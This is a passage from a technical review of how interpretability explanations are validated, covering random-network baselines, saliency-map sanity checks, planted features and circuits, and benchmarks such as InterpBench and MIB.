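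The claim that random heads matter more is weaker. The difference is less than 0.01, and its p-value is based on variation between the 280 suppressed genes, so it doesn't show how much one random set differs from another. The difference may also come from which layers the heads were in. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, the same score Kendiukhov got from the attention in layer 13. If the ablation test uses the attention in layer 13, removing heads in later layers can't affect the result. The regulatory signal was concentrated in late layers, so removing many of the top-ranked heads could have had no effect for this reason, while random heads from all layers would have included more early ones. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked heads would test this.

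### Random circuits need not score zero

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. To score a circuit, they divide the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's by the gap between the full model's outputs on the clean and corrupted questions. The score is 1 minus this ratio, or 0 if the ratio is above 1.

On multiple-choice exam questions, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2. This can happen because scores can't go below zero, so very poor results on some questions don't cancel out lucky ones on others. If a random circuit's ratios on five questions are 0.4, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, its scores are 0.6, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.12. Without a random baseline, we might think the circuit had captured 12% of the behaviour.

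On astronomy questions, EAP-IG's circuits did no better than random ones until they included about 100,000 of Llama-3.2-1B's 386,713 edges. Wu and Barez improved on this by paraphrasing each question nine times, finding a circuit for each of the ten versions, and keeping whichever scored best on the original question. With 5,000 edges, these circuits scored about 0.6.

Picking the best of ten circuits raises the score even if all ten are random, so a fair random baseline should also be the best of ten. That baseline's score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so the lead at 5,000 edges is too large for the extra tries to explain. At larger sizes, up to about 200,000 edges, the best of ten random circuits beat EAP-IG, but EAP-IG had only one try.

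Wu and Barez also removed each circuit and ran the rest of the model. The score was low whichever method had found the circuit, including methods whose circuits performed badly when run alone. Wu and Barez treat the low scores as evidence that the circuits are necessary, but almost any large disruption lowers the score, so this test can't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

### A floor and a ceiling

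A lead over a random baseline is also hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with small models that output 1 when their four input features all equal 1. The score is AOPC, the average fall in the output as we remove the features one by one.

| Model's output | Worst ranking | Random ranking, on average | Best ranking |
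|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The random column averages over all 24 possible orders. A perfect ranking beats random by 0.125 in the first model and by 0.275 in the second. The margin is larger in the second only because that model relies mainly on one feature. The worst ranking in the last model scores higher than the best ranking in the "or" model.

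Edin and colleagues found large differences in real classifiers too. On the same short reviews, the best possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They propose to rescale each score:

normalised score = (score − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

They found both limits by trying every order for short texts and using a beam search like Zhou and Shah's for longer ones. Scaling the scores to these limits changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but largely preserved the ranking of the attribution methods within each model. They found eleven published studies that had compared unscaled scores across models.

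Searching for the best score is harmless in this use because it sets the scale and doesn't count as evidence for an explanation. But the search may reach its maximum by exploiting how the model reacts to unnatural inputs, so even a correct explanation could score below 1.

Li and Subramani's necessity score has a similar limit. One of their models got only 57% of Boolean logic problems right. If the damaged model guessed "true" or "false" at random, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, so the necessity of any circuit could be at most 7 ÷ 57, or 0.12. We may therefore learn little about a circuit from its low necessity on that task.

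### Stricter tests

Shi and colleagues offer a harder standard than a same-size random set. They tested four published circuits and two from small transformers compiled from written programs. Each circuit had to pass three tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than each other on a given prompt. The circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time.
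- **Independence:** After ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's performance on each prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's. Any relationship means that the circuit left out something relevant.
- **Minimality:** Every edge in the circuit should matter more than most edges from random paths that the researchers add to it. The test corrects for the number of edges.

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, comes from a two-layer transformer. Greater-Than and Mary-and-John are the familiar GPT-2 small tasks.

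| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None, the outputs are identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The paper is inconsistent about the last result. Its main text says the circuit is minimal, but an appendix says fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. The Greater-Than circuit was far from minimal, since it could lose about half its edges without becoming less faithful. The Mary-and-John circuit could lose about a fifth of its edges.

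The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores the margin, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant problem, which is more likely with less data. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

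They also compared the circuits with random ones, but asked whether a circuit beats at least 90% of them. With 100 random circuits, a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. They then made the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The Mary-and-John and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

Beating even large random circuits is less demanding than it sounds, because a random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% contains all of a 50-edge circuit only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing how often random circuits contain the tested circuit with how often they match its faithfulness. If they match its faithfulness more often than they contain it, some other set of edges must do just as well. By this comparison, the induction circuit came closer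 to the ideal than the Python one.

Their strangest result came from a necessity test. For Mary-and-John and Greater-Than, patching the whole model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. Patching the whole model removes all the information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, so the extra damage from patching only the circuit can't come from lost information. It probably comes from mixing activations from two prompts. Comparing the circuit with a random set of the same size would not have revealed this.

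## What do tests on randomised networks rule out?

Besides comparing an explanation with a random baseline on the same network, researchers can run the explanation method on a randomised network, which has learned nothing. If the method gives nearly the same explanation for this network as for the trained one, the explanation probably doesn't describe anything the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks of this kind for saliency maps, the heatmaps that attribution methods produce for images. One check destroys the weights:

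1. Train an image classifier and make a saliency map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Make a new map for the same image and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact.

The other check breaks the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

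| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Guided Backprop | Map stays the same | Map changes but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

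Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heatmap by Guided Backprop's map. The resulting maps also stayed the same when the weights were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or training data. The detector's output closely resembled several of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. The outline of a bird in a saliency map therefore does not show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because the edge detector draws the same outline.

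### Why an untrained network can draw an outline

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines using a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine results that include that pixel were positive. In a uniform region this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

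The object stays visible in gradient × input for a different reason, which a linear model of four pixels illustrates:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with trained weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Random weight | −1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Score with random weights | 0 | 0 | −2 | −10 |

Both sets of scores rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, but in opposite orders when we keep the signs. With normally distributed random weights, the order by absolute value would stay the same about 94% of the time, because it changes only if pixel 3's weight is more than ten times as large as pixel 4's, ignoring signs. The signed rank correlation would average zero.

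Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high. The method therefore passes only if the researcher keeps the signs.

### Could both maps be right?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that similar maps from a trained network and a random one can both be correct. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network must use it, and a random network has nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they usually have one centred object.

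They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Their remedy is to average the difference between maps over several tasks that could include the same image:

Λ(x) = the sum, over tasks t, of [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. If S(x; Mₜ) clearly differs from S(x; M′) for any plausible task t, the saliency method depends on what the network learned.

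Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps from both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and looked different for the random ones.

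They demonstrate this with example maps and don't measure how often it happens. Still, the examples show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on training, so Adebayo and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every task. But they don't make an outline on an ordinary photograph more informative. If trained and random networks would both outline the bird, we learn little from the outline about what training added, even if it is correct.

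### Passing with noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first concerns how researchers measure similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Noise therefore scores very well even though it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this test.

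The second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the grass. A correct map should therefore give the grass a low score before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and a random weight makes the larger one's contribution to the next neuron positive. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the smaller activation then has about a 3% chance of contributing more.

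Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A correct explanation of such a network should hardly change, so a method that gives a very different map is probably worse.

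They also found that the check and ablation gave conflicting results. When they replaced the top-ranked patches of images with blurred copies, Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't show that Guided Backprop explains the network correctly, because a method that mainly recovers edges could also do well on ablation. Edges matter to most image classifiers, and in Hooker and colleagues' keep-and-retrain test even an edge filter chose more useful pixels than random selection did.

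Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the check only to see whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, not to rank methods by how much their explanations change.

### Two revised checks

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Their smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, then compares the averaged maps from the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that intact lower layers can't preserve the original structure.

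Their efficient version avoids comparing maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises after the whole network is randomised:

ξ = −(the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over all bins), and score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) ÷ ξ_trained

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. If 90% of a map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. A map of pure noise has the same entropy before and after the network is randomised, so it should score about zero.

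Removing noise worsened the results of gradient methods most, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. For the image classifier VGG-16, the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The efficient version of the test ranked Guided Backprop above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. It also ranked random scores lower than the original test did, but not always last.

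Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the three tests were. A reliable test should give similar results after small changes to the images or the network and different results after drastic ones. The original test never came first in 16 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. No version scored above 0.74 out of 1.

Every attribution method tested changed to some extent when the network was randomised, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test. That makes the test safer to interpret but not very useful for choosing between methods.

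### Failing and passing

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes sensitivity to a model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose we reverse the ranking in a correct explanation, so that the most important feature comes last. The reversed ranking is as wrong as it can be, but it changes just as much as the original when we randomise the weights.

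Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, provided that the correct explanation should have changed. Perhaps it shouldn't have changed if the image is a plain digit, or if only one layer of a ResNet was randomised. But when the trained and randomised networks clearly use different parts of an image and the maps stay the same, we can conclude that the method doesn't detect what changed.

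### A faithful circuit in a random network

The same comparison is possible for circuits. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them hardly changes the output, looks for a circuit that matches the full model. It doesn't require the full model to be good at anything. Suppose we reset the weights of a small network at random, and its output becomes

0.7 × A − 0.4 × B + 0.01 × C

Each edge again carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the full network outputs 0.31. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC keeps A and B and drops C. The circuit outputs 0.30, so its faithfulness is 97%. The circuit also passes a necessity test, because patching A and B lowers the output from 0.31 to 0.01.

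Both results are correct. A and B produce nearly all of this network's output, but they do so by chance, and the network has no learned behaviour to explain.

Methods that search for a direction inside the network can also succeed without learned weights. Makelov and colleagues randomised an MLP block in GPT-2, and distributed alignment search still succeeded there. The rest of the model was trained, though, so the patch could use what the later layers had learned.

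### Several explanations for one network

A method can more easily find an explanation in a random network if many different explanations would pass its test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations in networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a program to check every candidate. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. They also found that different algorithms matched the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

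An example with four hidden units shows how two circuits can tell incompatible stories. The network should answer "yes" if exactly one of its inputs, x and y, is 1. Its output is

(x or y) − (x and y) + (x only) + (y only)

and it answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5.

| x, y | First two units alone | Last two units alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
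| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair forms a circuit that gives the right answer every time. One circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network uses both algorithms, but a sufficiency test based on the answers can't distinguish between them.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, call this **non-identifiability**, a term from statistics for when the available observations don't determine a unique answer. In their framework, a researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The expected error of an explanation e is

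L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researcher considers unimportant.

A better test, such as a completeness test, can show what the first circuit leaves out. After we remove the "x or y" unit, the full network still gives the right answers, but the circuit never outputs "yes". Further tests require more experiments, though, and a very flexible class of explanations may fit all the results.

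That flexibility matters for causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and checks that intervening on a step has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. According to Méloux and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. One possible cause is the translation these methods require between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If the translation is complicated enough, it can do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

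### Readable features without training

Sparse autoencoders make another kind of explanation, a list of features that seem to represent concepts. They approximate an activation x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

in which each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, in the hope that each feature will then stand for something readable.

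Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features as follows:

1. Sample 100 features from each autoencoder.
2. Show a larger language model some texts that activate a feature, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
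3. Mark words in other texts, and ask the model to judge from the description which words activate the feature.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, but random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. Its features scored close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

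The random models' features were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured each feature's entropy, which is how widely its activation spreads over different tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random models, where features typically responded to one token or a few.

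The scores may be high because a random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can easily describe it. The description can be accurate even though training didn't produce the feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average readability score can't show that autoencoders find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

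They also calculated how much of a model's performance remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This measure makes sense only for the trained models, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they let the feature directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

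| Measure | Fully trained autoencoders | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is particularly relevant here because it measures the effect of an intervention. Changing features with partly random components edited the models about as well as changing fully trained features. A good editing score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder found the directions the model uses.

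The baselines did learn something, though. The third is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction learned in training. The results cast more doubt on the scores than on what the autoencoders learned.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration by the neuroscientists Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found voxels with a statistically significant response to the task.

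The analysis had tested a large number of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, a problem that a stricter threshold solves.

Random networks need a different remedy, because their activations still carry information about the input. Méloux and colleagues show this with probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict something from a network's activations. They gave film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged its activations over each review. A probe trained on these averages could predict whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy. The random model hadn't learned what "superb" means, but its activations depended on which words it received, and the probe could learn from the labels which activations went with positive reviews.

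Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with many random ones:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole method on each random network, including any search or training.
4. Count the number k of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one.

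The p-value is (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1), the same formula as for random sets of heads. But each random draw here is a whole network with its own best explanation, so the comparison accounts for the fact that a search can find some explanation in any network.

They tried it on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers showed an upward trend.
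- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers remained significantly better, and the size of the effect shrank a lot.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** The random versions kept the trained word embeddings, which already contain some geographical information. The final layers of the trained model were still far better, with a Z-score of about 25.

The test rules out some findings but not others. The sentiment result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing useful about sentiment, because the test used just 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that matches BERT by chance is enough to make a result non-significant. Correcting for tests on BERT's 12 layers, as the salmon study recommends, would require at least 239 random networks.

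### If ablation confirms the explanation too

Suppose a circuit in a trained network scores 97% for faithfulness in an ablation test, and circuits in random networks usually also score about 97%. The causal claim that the circuit's edges produce nearly all of the trained network's output may still be true, as it was for A and B in the random network. But the score was equally likely whether or not training had built a mechanism, so it is not evidence that one exists.

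The result of this comparison depends on which score we use. Suppose training turns the small random network into A + B + 0.02 × C, which outputs 2.02. The circuit of A and B now has a faithfulness of 99%, only slightly higher than the 97% before training. But patching A and B now lowers the output by 2 instead of 0.3, so the trained circuit scores much higher if we measure the size of the drop. We can infer from the larger drop that training strengthened these edges, but we can't infer what they compute.

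A test that compares circuits by their accuracy on the task can be too easy to pass. A randomised copy of GPT-2 small can't complete the Mary-and-John sentences, so no circuit inside it will do so reliably. Almost any circuit that keeps enough of the trained model will score higher, even if it relies on a shortcut.

An explanation can also score better on the trained network than on every random network because of an artefact that training created. In the earlier example, five imaginary heads supply a constant signal that later layers need. In a random network, no later layers have learned to depend on such a signal, so zeroing five heads would do much less damage. The claim that the five heads copy words would therefore pass the test easily and still be wrong.

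## What evidence is independent of the method?

To catch an artefact that training created, researchers need a correct answer that doesn't come from the explanation method. They can get one by designing the network or its training data so that they know beforehand which parts matter.

### Pixels that cannot matter

Researchers can be sure that a pixel doesn't affect an output if they cut the connection between them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, with a test called DiFull. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own path through the network and its own classification head, so no pixel in one photograph could affect another photograph's score. A method that explains the top-left photograph's score should therefore give all its positive credit to that photograph. A method that spread its credit evenly across the grid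 would give that photograph 25%.

The bottom-right photograph showed the same class of object as the top-left one. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so can't distinguish them. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the score changes, also did poorly, because pixels in the other photographs get some of the credit for any relevant pixels visible at the same time. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were nearly perfect.

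Those three methods were almost certain to pass DiFull, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. They give that pixel no credit, however wrong they are about the connected pixels. Guided Backprop passed even though its maps often stay the same when researchers randomise the model's weights. Passing DiFull is therefore weak evidence for a method, although failing it is strong evidence against one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't be used to judge how a method divides credit within the right photograph.

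In another version of the test, where the network could use the whole grid, gradient methods put positive credit outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it, and blurring greatly improved the maps from Integrated Gradients. Blurring also raised ROAR and ROAD scores, but there it might only have changed the shape of the gaps left by removal. The grid test removes nothing, so its result suggests that some of the improvement in those scores came from better maps. But each photograph fills a quarter of the grid, so a map can score well by getting only the rough location right.

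### Planted features

To find out whether a method detects what does matter, researchers can plant a feature that the model has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did so with photographs of birds:

1. Take photographs of two similar species and assign the labels at random, so that the birds themselves predict nothing.
2. Alter every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it.
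3. Train a classifier, and keep it if its accuracy is above 95%. It can reach this only by using the alteration.
4. Measure what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls in the region of the alteration.

Zhou and Shah's planted words worked similarly. In photographs without a watermark, the relevant region is where the watermark would have been, because the classifier can use its absence as evidence.

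About 70 of the 100 classifiers were accurate enough. A correct explanation should put nearly 100% of the attribution in the altered region, but no method did so consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, while the altered region covered 40% of the image on average. Methods were often better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that its absence mattered.

Faint noise across the rest of the image can lower this measure substantially. Suppose the altered region is a tenth of the image and its pixels score five times as high as the rest on average. The region would stand out clearly on a heatmap, but its share of the total score would be only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

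Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the classifier must have relied on the articles to be right over 97% of the time. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network used only the objects at the edge, so a method that ignored the central ones would have been right. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier test with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its designers assumed the background was the correct explanation, but a classifier could do well using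 either the background or the animal. Randomising the labels with respect to the animals prevents the classifier from using the animal to predict them.

### Planted circuits

For circuits, researchers can write the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller et al. and Shi et al. used models of this kind. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains how the compiler turns rules about which positions to compare into attention matrices, and functions with a limited set of inputs into lookup tables.

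Compiled models provide a known answer, but they are less realistic than trained networks. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and it stores each variable in its own subspace, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same space. *Tracr* warns that results may not generalise to real models.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to plant circuits in more natural weights. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. They trained each one as follows:

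1. Decide which part of the new transformer should do the job of each part of the planned circuit.
2. Patch a part of the planned circuit with its activation from another input, do the same to the matching part of the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output.
3. Patch a part of the transformer that should be outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the answer.
4. Train on ordinary inputs as well, so that the unpatched model gives the right answers.

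Parts outside the planned circuit still affected the output when the third training step was left out. Models trained with that step had weights distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the new, ordinary and compiled models and removed the parts it rejected. The new models' accuracy then tracked that of the ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

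They then compared how well different search methods separated the circuit's edges from the other edges in 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between these two methods when they judged them largely against circuits found by hand. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

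Plain EAP may have failed because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, possibly because the models had been trained until every patching test succeeded. A failure caused by unusually small gradients needn't carry over to large models, though Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful circuits in large ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention the general worry that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

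The known answer also depends on how activations are replaced. Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits by patching in activations from other inputs. Only the circuit matters under this kind of patching or when activations are replaced with their means, but parts outside the circuit also matter when activations are replaced with zeros. A search that uses patching is therefore checked against an answer that was itself defined by patching. Testing ten of these models, Geng and colleagues found that a faithfulness score can be higher for a wrong circuit than for the known correct one.

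Researchers can test a method by planting a feature in the training data, which keeps the training natural but leaves the model's mechanism partly uncertain. They can also plant the mechanism itself, which makes it known but the training unnatural. A method that succeeds at both tests is more credible than one that succeeds at only one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model, in which researchers train a similar model that has to use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

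### Predicting an ablation without ablating

Researchers can also test an explanation on the real model by computing scores with one operation and using them to predict the results of another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, score components from a single ordinary run of a language model, without gradients or patching. Let c be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. Its influence on a later MLP block is

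‖c W‖

where W is the matrix through which the block reads its input. For a later attention head, they calculate how much c adds to the head's attention score at each position, then take the standard deviation. Adding the same amount everywhere wouldn't change where the head attends. They sum these values over all later blocks or heads.

To check the scores, they subtracted c from the input of either the later attention layers or the later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted 200 held-out sentences. They did this for 156 components in Pythia-6.9B. The average rank correlation between score and this damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. In four smaller Pythia models, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

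The experiment tested about five components per layer. With so few, a single layer could easily show a high correlation by chance, but an average over about 30 layers could not. However, the components were chosen from across the range of scores, which makes their order easier to predict than if their scores were similar.

The score and the ablation still both depend on the vector c and the path it takes to later layers. A long vector tends to produce a high score and a large disturbance when removed, whatever information it carries. Comparing the scores with the length of c alone would show how much of the correlation length explains. We also can't infer what a component does in a particular task from damage to general text prediction.

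In a second experiment, Chen, Plaat and van Stein traced which components fed the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. The connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching ranked near the top. But the method also gave a lot of credit to heads in layer 0, whether or not the prompt contained the task. When the prompts used three different names instead of repeating one, the circuit's own components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer-0 heads hardly changed. A large contribution is therefore not enough to show that a component matters for the task.

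In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) make their predictions in one model and run their ablations in another. They study FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They replace its MLP blocks with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret, and hold the attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate the influence of one feature on another by simple addition, and these influences form a graph. An ablation in this replacement model would agree with the graph by construction, so they run the ablations in the original FLUX.1.

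For each of 86 graphs, the 30 most influential features were removed one at a time from the original model's activations, and the change in the other 29 was measured, giving 870 pairs per graph. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature.

This prediction could have failed if the replacement model had worked differently from the original. But the researchers still use the transcoders to define what they remove and what they measure, test on the same prompts, and use the graph to choose which features to test. A mechanism that the transcoders miss can't appear in the results. For image features, reconstruction errors and unexplored parts of the graph account for about 30% of the quantity that the graphs explain. The correlation also ignores signs, so a graph that confused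 features that help each other with those that suppress each other would score just as well.

### A public benchmark

A public benchmark tests a method in ways its inventors didn't choose. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets four tasks for models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B: the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload circuits for scoring on a private test set. The private Mary-and-John prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

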